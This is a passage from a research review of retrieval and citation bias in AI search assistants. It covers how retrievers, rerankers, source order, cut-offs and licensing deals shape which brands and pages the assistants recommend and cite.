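where R_b is the score of the system's answers, E_b the score of the retrieved documents, and L_b the score of the model's answers without documents. The sensitivity s measures how strongly the answers follow the documents, and ε is whatever remains. On all six models, the answers moved roughly in a straight line as the embedder's slant changed.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B on political questions show how to use the formula. With the original embedder, the documents scored −0.43 and the answers −0.50. The answers were balanced when the documents scored 0.40. A line through those two points has a slope of

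s = 0.50 / (0.40 + 0.43) ≈ 0.60.

Making the documents 0.10 more conservative therefore makes the answers about 0.06 more conservative. With balanced documents, the answers would score −0.60 × 0.40 = −0.24, which still leans liberal. If every document is either liberal or conservative, balancing the answers takes about 70 conservative documents for every 30 liberal ones.

The same calculation shows a weakness in the formula. Without documents, Llama scored −0.85, much further from zero than −0.24. The formula assigns the difference of 0.61 to ε, its term for noise from sources such as document quality. A gap this large in one direction is hardly noise. One likely cause is the prompt, which included the instruction to answer "based on the CONTEXT" only when there was a document. L_b is therefore a poor measure of how much the model's own bias affects an answer written from sources, for the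 same reason that a search-off test is. The line's value at E_b = 0 is a better measure.

Sensitivity also varies between models. The same method gives Llama 3.1 405B a slope of about 1.0 on political questions, so the larger model followed its documents more closely. An embedder with 109 million parameters could offset this model's bias. Balanced recommendations from a shopping assistant would therefore not show that both the search and the model are neutral, because a search that favours small brands could be cancelling out a model that favours large ones.

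Deliberately slanting the search could make its results less useful. The original embedder scored 0.526 on a general benchmark of search quality, and the versions that balanced the answers scored between 0.48 and 0.53. The loss was small, but the benchmark did not measure whether each user still received the best document for their question.

### Separating the collection, the retriever and the model

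In Kim and colleagues' formula, E_b combines the slant of the collection and the slant of the retriever. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They gave models access to a collection of biographies of historical figures and asked the models to choose between a man and a woman who both fitted a description, such as Plato and Susanne Langer for an influential philosopher.

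The collection scored −0.49 on the same scale from −1 to 1, or about three men for every woman. The documents that the retriever ranked first scored −0.80, or nine men for every woman. Llama 3.1 8B scored only −0.07 without documents, but −0.80 when given the top document. The bias therefore came almost entirely from the retrieval layer, and the collection accounted for more than half of it. The retriever's additional slant was not necessarily unfair, since the men's biographies may have matched the questions better.

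On political questions, by contrast, retrieval reduced Llama's bias. The collection was balanced, the retriever's top-ranked documents scored −0.12, and reading one document moved Llama's score from −0.72 to −0.30. Retrieval can therefore add bias to a neutral model or reduce it in a biased one.

Refusals complicate these scores because a refusal counts as zero. Mistral 7B refused every gender question when it had no documents, so its score was zero. With one document, it refused fewer than 1% of them and scored −0.78. An assistant that declines to name any moisturiser would also appear perfectly fair, so an auditor should report how often the assistant answers.

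### How much each position counts

An assistant usually reads several documents, and the model may give more weight to some positions than to others. Zhao and colleagues therefore extended the formula to k documents:

R_b = Σ w_p × E_b^p + L_b + ε, summed over positions p = 1 to k.

E_b^p is the average slant of the documents in position p, and w_p is the weight of that position. To estimate the weights, the researchers kept the documents about each group in separate stores. For each position, their program drew from the first group's store with probability m and otherwise from the second group's, which gives an average slant of 2m − 1. They tried 36 combinations of slants for two documents, 64 for three and 243 for five, and fitted the formula to the resulting answers.

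Here is an invented example with two moisturisers, A and B. A score of 1 means that the model always recommends A, and −1 means that it always recommends B. Suppose the weights of three positions are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model leans towards A by 0.15 when the documents are balanced. If the first review favours A and the other two favour B, the score is

0.4 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25,

so the model recommends A in 62.5% of its answers. If the first and third reviews change places, the score is

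−0.4 − 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.15 = −0.35,

and the share falls to 32.5%. The model has read the same three reviews, but their order has cost A 30 percentage points.

The fitted weights differed between models and topics. On political questions, Llama and Gemma relied most on the first documents, while Qwen used all positions more evenly. On gender questions, Qwen gave more weight to later documents. On combinations left out of the fitting, the formula explained 90 to 99% of the variance for political questions, but only 40% for Gemma on gender questions with five documents, possibly because Gemma refused so many of those questions. Some weights in the five-document gender tests were negative, meaning a document in that position pushed the answer away from the document's slant. The formula adds up the documents' separate effects, so it cannot represent a review that matters only because it contradicts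 another one.

The researchers then used the weights to choose relevant documents that would keep the score within 0.1 of zero. On political questions with three documents, they reduced Llama's score from −0.24 to −0.06 and kept 99.5% of the available relevance. On gender questions with two documents, they moved its score from −0.80 to 0.02 but kept only 88.5% of the relevance, because the collection had fewer suitable documents about women. The same limit would apply to a new moisturiser with only two reviews on the web, because a reranker can only promote existing pages.

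### A cut-off that hides a preference

An assistant's developers also decide how many documents to pass to the model. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou showed how much this setting can matter. They reused their lists of one known skincare brand and nine invented ones with identical specifications. An OpenAI embedder compared each product's description with a query combining the shopper's profile and the product type, and the pipeline passed either the five closest products or all ten to the model.

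The known brand ranked 8.5 out of 10 in similarity on average. The model recommended it in none of 179 trials when given five products, and in all 180 trials when given all ten.

The models' preference for the known brand was the same in both conditions. With a cut-off of five, an auditor would have seen no sign of it and might even have concluded that the assistant was biased against famous brands. The similarity scores that caused this were close, averaging 0.447 for the known brand and 0.471 for the invented ones. Many invented names, such as LuxeSilk Moisture and SunGuardia, suggested what the product was for, which may have brought their descriptions closer to the query.

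In another condition, one invented brand's description also mentioned dermatologists and a clinical trial. With a cut-off of five, the known brand now reached the model in 11 of 180 trials and won all 11. In those trials, the added claims had made the invented brand's description slightly less similar to the query, so it fell below the cut-off and the known brand moved from sixth place, where it could not win, to fifth.

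Chu and Hou's pipeline had no reranker or query rewriting, and it gave every brand one description. The example shows why an experimenter should test several cut-offs before attributing a low recommendation rate to the model. It does not show that retrieval usually hurts known brands, because search brought up famous brands far more often than obscure ones in the audits described earlier.

### Testing the reranker

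To test a reranker, an experimenter saves the candidates that the retriever finds for each question. The same model then answers from the candidates in the retriever's original order, in the reranker's order, and in a different reranker's order, reading the same number of documents each time.

If the retriever finds 50 pages and the model reads five, the reranker affects which five it reads and in what order. The experimenter can separate these effects by first shuffling the five pages in each condition. Any remaining difference between the answers comes from the choice of pages. Restoring the reranker's order then shows how much the order adds.

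A reranker may promote a moisturiser's page because the page answers the question best, so a change in the recommendations does not by itself show that the reranker favours the brand. To test for favouritism, the experimenter has to swap the brand names on the candidate pages and run the reranker again. Many rerankers are language models that learned about brands in training. If such a reranker promotes a page because it recognises the name, the bias comes from the reranker's training but is retrieval-layer bias for the answering model, and retraining the answering model would not remove it.

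The reranker should also receive the candidates in several orders. According to *Multi-view-guided Passage Reranking with Large Language Models* (2025), most rerankers that compare a whole list of passages at once are sensitive to the list's order. A passage that the retriever favors can therefore keep its advantage after reranking.

The name-swap experiment by Monaco and colleagues, in which models ranked a page higher when it kept its true names, comes close to testing a reranker for brand bias. But the models were general assistants that also had to write an answer. A commercial reranker may be a smaller model trained only to judge relevance, and it might know less about brands.

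*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) offers a partial parallel for publishers. Swapping the prestige details of high- and low-prestige papers while keeping their content the same changed 39.2% of the recommendations, though only 40.9% of those changes favoured the more prestigious side. Raising the apparent prestige of just one paper changed 21.7% of the recommendations, and 68.2% of those changes favoured the more prestigious side. These results concern final recommendations, so they do not establish that a reranker would respond the same way.

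### Rerankers and publication dates

*Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested rerankers more directly for a preference for recent pages. Seven language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, reranked 100 passages for each of 129 queries. The researchers then gave every passage an invented publication date, starting with 1 January 2025 for the last-ranked passage and going back one year for each passage above it, so the top passage was dated 1926. The models then reranked the dated list.

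The average date of the top ten passages became 0.8 to 4.8 years more recent, depending on the model and the set of queries. Passages moved 1.8 to 5.3 places on average. Larger models' rankings generally changed less than those of smaller models, but every model showed the effect.

The design exaggerates the bias. Because the top ten passages had the oldest dates, even a random reshuffling would have brought newer dates into the top ten. The second run also started from the list that the model had already reranked, which gave the model another chance to sort the passages. A run with the same date on every passage would measure how much movement these two factors cause. They probably do not explain all the movement, since one passage moved 95 places, which is hard to attribute to random changes.

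A second test by Fang and colleagues used pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. After a model chose one, the researchers dated that passage 1980 and the other 2025, then asked again. The dates reversed up to 25% of the choices on average.

A preference for recent pages can help shoppers when old reviews describe products that are no longer on sale. But it also favours brands whose publishers update a page's date after a trivial edit. Two equally good moisturisers could then rank differently because one company updates its website every week.

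The reranker's instructions can also affect its biases. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 score passages from 1 to 5. When asked to rate general quality, both models scored machine-written passages higher than human-written ones with the same facts. When asked how suitable a passage was for answering a particular question, GPT-3.5 no longer showed a significant difference, but Llama 2 still scored its own passages 0.2 to 0.6 points higher, so the claim in the paper's title holds only for GPT-3.5. Both models are now old, but the comparison is still a good reason to test a reranker with the exact prompt it uses in production.

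### The same sources in a different order

Chen and Koudas tested how much the order of the sources matters to the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. For each of 100 questions from their two markets, they selected eight real sources that ChatGPT or Gemini had used in the replay. The models received each source's title and the three paragraphs closest to the question. The researchers rotated the sources through all eight positions. They repeated this with different rank labels and with no labels, which gave 9,600 answers.

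ChatGPT's model cited a source in 60% of answers when the source came first and in 43% when it came last, an estimated difference of 17.6 points (95% interval 15.1 to 20.3). Gemini's model cited the same source in 57 to 59% of answers wherever it appeared, and the difference between first and last place was −0.4 points (−2.3 to 1.6).

A reranker can therefore affect which pages ChatGPT's model cites just by reordering pages the model would read anyway. Order had no detectable effect on Gemini's model in this test, so a reranker would have to change which pages that model reads to affect its citations. The experiment used small models and measured citations, not recommendations. The Gemini result may not apply to longer source lists or to the choice of brands.

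Order is also only part of the reason ChatGPT cites highly ranked pages. In the replay, it cited pages in first place 3.6 times as often as pages in places six to ten. In the experiment, moving a source from last place to first made a citation only 1.4 times as likely. The two settings differ, but the original ranking still predicted citations when the researchers varied the order. ChatGPT's search system therefore tends to give high ranks to pages that the model is more likely to cite in any position. The ranking may identify useful pages, or the search system and the model may select for some of the same features.

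### What outsiders can see

An outsider cannot run the clean reranker test on these commercial engines. Gemini's interface returns no ranked list. ChatGPT's interface returns one, but it is already pooled and reordered, as the replay showed. The list does not show which query found a page, where the page ranked before reranking, or which candidates the reranker removed.

Outsiders can still look for patterns in ChatGPT's list. Chen and Koudas found that a page's rank had a correlation of 0.20 with how closely its meaning matched the queries and 0.08 with how well its keywords matched. Most of the order therefore depends on signals they could not observe, which might include a website's reputation, the dates of its pages or a preference for known brands.

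Without access to a search engine's internal records, an auditor can't always tell which component introduced a bias. If a moisturiser's page is low on ChatGPT's list, the auditor can move it to the top, give the same pages to the model and see whether the recommendation changes. But if the page is missing from the list, the auditor can't tell whether the retriever failed to find it or the reranker removed it.

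## What citations show about the origin of a recommendation

Comparing a finished answer with the pages it cites doesn't reliably show which recommendations came from the search and which came from the model's training. Suppose an assistant recommends five moisturisers and links to three web pages, which between them name only two of the five brands. The other three brands may have appeared on pages that the model retrieved but did not link to, and the model might have recommended the first two even without searching.

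### Three places to look for a source

The number of brands without a source depends on which sources one checks. Cited pages are those the answer links to. Returned pages are those the engine reports with its answer, and they can include pages the answer doesn't link to. A snippet may leave out a brand that the full page names.

Chen and Koudas found that when ChatGPT named a brand that was not in the question, none of the pages it cited mentioned that brand in 46% of cases. But in their replay, ChatGPT consulted about 26 pages per question and cited three, so many of these names could have come from pages it did not cite. The researchers also obtained usable text from only 63% of the URLs that the engines cited, and some of the unreadable pages may have mentioned the brand.

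Monaco and colleagues took 30,006 brand mentions from answers for which the engine had searched, downloaded the pages the search returned, and looked for the brand's name in the text. They found it for 95.5% of GPT's mentions, 60.9% of Gemini's and 97.3% of Perplexity's. Another 24.9% of Gemini's mentions were unverifiable because at least one page was unreadable. For the remaining 14% or so, every page was readable and none contained the brand's name. GPT had no mentions of this kind, but the rule makes them rare, since a single unreadable page makes a missing name unverifiable.

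Chen and colleagues checked snippets. In their GPT-4o experiment, described earlier, 16% of the names in the model's rankings were in none of the snippets it had read. For SUVs, the share varied greatly by brand:

| | Honda | Toyota | Kia | Chevrolet | Cadillac | Infiniti |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearances without a snippet | 3% | 6% | 10% | 26% | 58% | 73% |

In this experiment, a recommended name that is missing from the snippets is good evidence that the model drew on memory, because the researchers knew all the text the model had been given. A few of these cases could still be spelling mismatches, such as a snippet that contains "Chevy" when the model recommended "Chevrolet".

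| Engine | Where the researchers looked | Names without a source |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (Chen and Koudas) | Cited pages | 46% |
| GPT (Monaco and colleagues) | Returned pages | 0 to 4.5% |
| Gemini (Monaco and colleagues) | Returned pages | 14 to 39% |
| Perplexity (Monaco and colleagues) | Returned pages | At most 2.7% |
| GPT-4o (Chen and colleagues) | Snippets | 16% |

The low end of each range assumes that every unverifiable mention has a source, and the high end assumes that none does. The studies also used different models and questions, but where the researchers looked for sources can affect the results more than either. In the 90-day collection by Chen and Koudas, 96% of Perplexity's answers contained no links, so a check of cited pages would have classed nearly every brand it named as unsupported. Monaco and colleagues checked the list of search results that Perplexity returns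 with each answer and found nearly every brand there.

The choice of measure can also change which engine looks biased. Monaco and colleagues took each brand's mention rate, and the rate at which answers cited its own website, and divided each by the average for that engine and sector. Brands with ten times as many Google searches had mention rates that were higher by 0.56 times the average on Gemini and 0.57 times on Perplexity. For citation rates, the differences were 0.18 and 0.83 times the average. An auditor who counted only citations would conclude that Perplexity favoured popular brands far more than Gemini did, although the two favoured them about equally in the text.

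### When a brand has no source

In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how many pages assistants visit without citing them. They used 13,929 answers that 11 search models gave to users of LMArena, a website for comparing models, in March and April 2025. For each answer, they compared the pages in the search log with the links in the text.

| | GPT-4o models | Gemini | Perplexity's Sonar |
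|---|---|---|---|
| Median pages visited | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Answers with no page visit in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |

Gemini visited pages for 66% of its answers but cited pages in only 8%. In the 58% where it visited pages but cited none, a brand taken from a web page would have looked like one from its training data. The gap between pages visited and pages cited was 76% larger for shopping questions than for others. In Chen and Koudas's 2026 collection, Gemini cited an average of ten pages per answer, so it has either changed since or behaves differently on other questions.

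The GPT-4o models appeared to cite every page they read, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had removed uncited pages from the log, partly because 7% of the pages these models cited were missing from it. The lists that Chen and Koudas obtained in 2026 included every cited page and many uncited ones. If a log omits uncited pages, even an auditor who checks the returned pages can conclude that a brand came from the model's training when the model had read about it in a search result. However, Strauss and colleagues assumed that every page in the log was relevant, and some of the uncited pages may have contributed nothing to the answer.

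Models also differ in how often they cite the pages they visit. Each LMArena question went to two models, so the researchers could measure how many more citations a model gave for each extra page it visited. The figure was 0.19 for one version of Perplexity's Sonar and about 0.45 for another. If a company switched its monitoring from one version to the other, its count of unsupported mentions could change even if both versions drew on the same training knowledge and the same pages.

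An answer with no links is sometimes better evidence that the model answered from memory than one unlinked brand among several linked ones. In data from Strauss and colleagues, 95% of GPT-4o's answers without citations had no logged page visits, compared with 37% of Gemini's and 18% of Sonar's. The 95% may be too high because the log was trimmed.

The results from Chen and Koudas allow a similar estimate for a newer ChatGPT model. As mentioned earlier, their original answers had no citation in 83.1% of cases when ChatGPT did not search in the replay, and in 7.1% when it did. Overall, 30.8% of the original answers had no citation. If s is the share of questions on which ChatGPT searches, then

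0.831 × (1 − s) + 0.071 × s = 0.308,

which gives s ≈ 0.69. The questions on which it did not search therefore account for 0.831 × 0.31 / 0.308, or about 84%, of the answers without links. This assumes that ChatGPT searched on the same questions in the replay as in the original collection.

Tannenbaum asked a ChatGPT model 16 questions that parents might ask, ten times each, with search available. Four of the questions never produced a citation. In those 40 answers, the model never named the organisation he was studying, but it named one established competitor 30 times and another 28 times. This pattern fits a model answering from memory, though he does not rule out a search that was missing from the record.

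Gemini's results in the Italian audit do not fit the idea that brands without a matching page usually came from memory, since those brands should then be mostly well-known. The most popular fifth of brands made up 39.7% of the mentions with no matching page and 40.2% of those with one. The least popular fifth made up 14.0% of the mentions with no matching page and only 6.8% of those with one. Some of these obscure names may have come from pages that Gemini did not report, or that changed before the researchers downloaded them.

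Chen and Koudas offer better evidence that memory contributes. When the cited pages supported two brands equally, a brand in ChatGPT's prior had 5.8 times the odds of appearing in the answer compared with one outside it. But ChatGPT often searches for brands in its prior, so it may have retrieved more support for them from pages it did not cite.

### When a brand has a source

A page that supports a recommendation may have had no part in causing it. The model can generate a moisturiser's name from its parameters, search for that name, and then link to a real, relevant and favourable page about the product. An auditor can sometimes detect this from the first query, but not from the link.

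The model can also add a link after it has chosen the brand. A language model generates its answer in order, and a link usually follows the claim it supports. The brand's name is therefore already in the text, and the model only has to find a suitable page among the retrieved pages. *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) cites Wallat and colleagues for the point that a model can cite a source without having relied on it.

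A match can also be a coincidence. An article that lists 30 moisturisers will "support" a recommendation of any of them, and famous brands appear in many such articles. Interpreting a figure like GPT's 95.5% requires knowing how often the returned pages also mention comparable brands that the answer left out. If they mention 90% of those too, finding a recommended brand on a page is weak evidence of why the model recommended it.

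A page that an assistant cites may contribute little to its answer. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) broke AI answers into single factual statements and used a language model to check which cited pages supported each one. In Google's AI Overviews, forum and social media pages supported the statements 22 percentage points less than the average cited page did. An answer can therefore cite a Reddit thread while taking most of its content from elsewhere. However, the questions were mostly factual, and the measure is sensitive to how it combines the parts of a page. For example, short pages seemed to contribute much less than average when the researchers used the best-matching part of each page, but most of that difference disappeared when they averaged over all parts.

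A citation is better evidence that a recommendation came from search when the model has little information about the brand from training. In the home-internet market studied by Chen and Koudas, ChatGPT had 4.2 times the odds of naming a brand when it cited a third-party page that named it. For small software vendors, citing such a page multiplied the odds by 39.7. If a brand had a 10% chance of being named without such a page, its chance with one would be about 32% at the first ratio and 82% at the second. Both ratios are associations, and they may partly reflect the model choosing a brand first and then looking for a page to cite. But ChatGPT's model seldom names the small software vendors without searching, so memory is a less likely explanation for those recommendations.

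An experimenter could test whether a source affected a recommendation by replacing it with a page of similar length and having the model answer the same question many times with each set of sources. Suppose the model recommends a moisturiser in 70% of answers with the original page and 65% without it. The page then accounts for only 5 percentage points, even if the model cites it every time it recommends the moisturiser. Other pages may name the same moisturiser, so the experimenter should also try replacing all of them at once.

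### Changing how a page looks without changing what it says

Selvam and Ghosh tested what leads a model to cite one page more than another when both support the same fact. They had a GPT-5.4 agent answer 129 everyday questions using its own searches, and saved every message and search result. They then selected 113 pairs of pages that came from the same search and supported the same fact, without considering where the pages had ranked or whether the agent had cited them. For 103 of the pairs, a human reviewer agreed that both pages supported the fact.

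One page in each pair was the target. A language model wrote two versions of it with the same facts, one in continuous prose and one using headings with lists or a table. The researchers put each version above and below the rival page, which made four conditions per pair and 452 in total. In each condition, GPT-5.4 wrote a new final answer with search disabled and the rest of the saved exchange unchanged.

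The prose version received an average of 2.69 citations per answer. The structured version received 0.50 more (95% interval 0.20 to 0.84), with each underlying fact weighted equally. The rival's citations hardly changed, and answers did not contain more citations overall. The share of answers that cited the target at all rose by 4.5 percentage points, but this effect was less certain (−1.4 to 10.4).

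The researchers also had a language model check whether the answers stated the fact that both pages supported. The structured version made almost no difference (0.8 points, −1.7 to 3.2), even though the target page received more credit for the fact. A page can therefore gain links without the answer saying anything new. If an assistant links more often to a moisturiser company's page after a redesign, the page does not necessarily have more influence on what the assistant recommends.

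Page order affected citations much less than the original searches suggested. In those searches, the agent cited 85.1% of the pages ranked first and 42.8% of those ranked fifth, a gap of 42.3 points. Moving the target above its rival raised its chance of being cited by 7.9 points, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests. In a separate set of 56 pairs, the effect was 0.0 points (−5.4 to 5.4). Most swaps moved a page only a few places within one set of five results, so these findings do not contradict the 17.6-point difference that Chen and Koudas found between first and last place among eight sources. They do suggest that most of the 42.3-point gap came from differences between the pages, such as relevance.

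The researchers also regenerated 120 answers without changing anything, and the target gained or lost its citation in 15% of cases. An auditor who asks 100 questions once before a change and once after it should therefore expect about 15 pages to gain or lose their citation by chance.

Selvam and Ghosh instructed their agent to cite heavily, and a typical answer contained 29 citations. Structure might matter more or less in an assistant that links to only two or three pages. The experiment also concerned facts, not brand recommendations. It kept both pages in every condition, so it shows what can change which page is cited, but not whether the model would have stated the fact without the page.

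### A company's model of how brands reach the answer

Tannenbaum also examined which signals accompany a brand mention. His company, Aiso, sells software for measuring visibility in AI search, and he declares this conflict of interest. The study is observational, and the data come from 75 of the company's projects. He describes two routes to a mention. The search may bring up evidence for the brand, which the assistant then uses, or the assistant may name the brand without such evidence. He combines them in an approximate formula:

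P(mention) ≈ P₀ + (1 − P₀) × P(L) × P(S | L).

P₀ is the chance that the assistant mentions a brand without evidence from the search, P(L) is the chance that the search brings up evidence for the brand, and P(S | L) is the chance that the assistant then names it. The total chance of a mention is P₀ + (1 − P₀) × P(L) × P(S | L). If the three values for a moisturiser are 10%, 40% and 50%, the total is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.50, or 28%. The formula treats the two routes as independent, but a model that learned about a brand in training is also more likely to search for it, which raises P(L).

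Tannenbaum then checked the record of each answer to see whether the brand's own website was among the sources and whether a search query included the brand's name. The table shows how often the answers named the brand when none of the users' questions had mentioned it.

| Signal in the record | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| Brand's website only | 49.0% | 58.4% |
| Brand's name in a query only | 64.4% | 84.8% |
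| Both | 91.4% | 100% |

The figures for a name in a query only are the least certain, because they come from 59 GPT answers and 33 Gemini answers.

Answers that cite a brand's website are more likely to name the brand partly because an assistant that recommends a product has a reason to link to the place that sells it. Suppose an assistant chooses brands entirely from memory. It recommends a moisturiser in 20% of its answers, links to the maker's website in half of those, and never links to it otherwise. The 10% of answers with the link all name the moisturiser, as do one in nine of the remaining 90%. The mention rate is therefore 100% with the link and 11% without it, although the search had no effect on the choice.

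For one organisation, Tannenbaum's GPT results look almost exactly like this. GPT named the organisation in all 30 answers that cited its website and in 9.5% of the 169 that did not. Tannenbaum also compared repeated answers to the same question, but this does not remove the problem, because the imaginary assistant would show the same gap on a single question.

In the full dataset, links are not only a consequence of recommendations. When the brand's website was the only signal, 903 of 1,769 GPT answers cited the website without naming the brand. GPT must have used those websites for something else, perhaps general advice about dry skin from a moisturiser company's blog. Some of the remaining association may therefore come from what the model read. An experimenter could measure how much by randomly removing the brand's website from the search results before the model answers.

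Tannenbaum also fitted a statistical model that predicts whether an answer will name the brand. He tested it on the latest 30% of the answers and measured its AUC, the chance that it scores a random answer that names the brand higher than a random one that does not. Guessing would score 0.5. Using the brand's record in earlier answers to the same question, the model's AUC was 0.937 on GPT and 0.917 on Gemini. Using signals from the current search and the type of question, it was 0.880 and 0.840. With all of these inputs combined, it was 0.963 and 0.942.

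The brand's earlier record, which Tannenbaum calls its "prior", does not measure what the model learned in training, because a brand that the search finds every week will also have a strong record. The high AUC shows that brand mentions are fairly predictable, but it would be just as high if the stability came from the web instead of the model's weights.

### Licensing deals

An assistant may also link to a publisher because of a contract. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports about 280 content licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies as of April 2026. OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, was reportedly worth more than $250 million.

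Such a deal can affect citations by giving the developer more of the publisher's text for training, which could change the model's weights, or by letting the assistant's search read pages the publisher had blocked. According to *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), some agreements also require OpenAI to link directly to the publisher's website when ChatGPT uses its content. A required link does not show that the model is biased toward the publisher or that the search ranked its pages highly.

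Popularity makes the effect of a licensing deal on citations hard to measure. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) points out that large publishers can use their size to negotiate good terms, while small ones struggle to get paid at all. Licensed publishers would therefore probably receive more citations than small unlicensed ones even if the deals had no effect.

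Comparing assistants helps because a publisher's fame is the same for all of them. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that models from the same company cited similar news outlets, while OpenAI's models differed markedly from Google's and Perplexity's, with an average similarity below 0.33, where 1 means the same outlets in the same proportions. Different deals with publishers or different search indexes could produce this pattern.

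In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Models rated the BBC highly when researchers asked them to compare news outlets, so bias against it in the models is unlikely to explain the gap. The BBC tells AI crawlers not to read its website and has threatened legal action against companies that do. The study suggests that developers who respect those restrictions cite it less, and that their models often reach the right answer through secondary sources. An answer may therefore link to another outlet for a story the BBC reported first. But blocking a crawler does not always keep a page out of the answers. Chen and Koudas found that 7.1% of the pages ChatGPT cited were off limits to its search crawler.

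These comparisons do not separate the effect of a licence from the effects of popularity or access. A better test would follow a publisher before and after it signs a licence with one AI company but not another. Suppose the publisher's share of citations rises from 2% to 5% on the signing company's assistant and from 2% to 3% on the other. A change in the publisher's popularity should affect both assistants, so subtracting the second rise from the first leaves 2 percentage points that may come from the deal.

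Even those 2 points could come from access alone, because publishers often unblock crawlers when they sign deals. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* counted 484 websites that stopped blocking OpenAI's GPTBot crawler between August 2023 and October 2024, many of them owned by publishers with announced deals. Publishers that unblocked the crawler without a deal would be a useful comparison group, but they are hard to identify because some of the smaller websites that unblocked it may have signed private deals.
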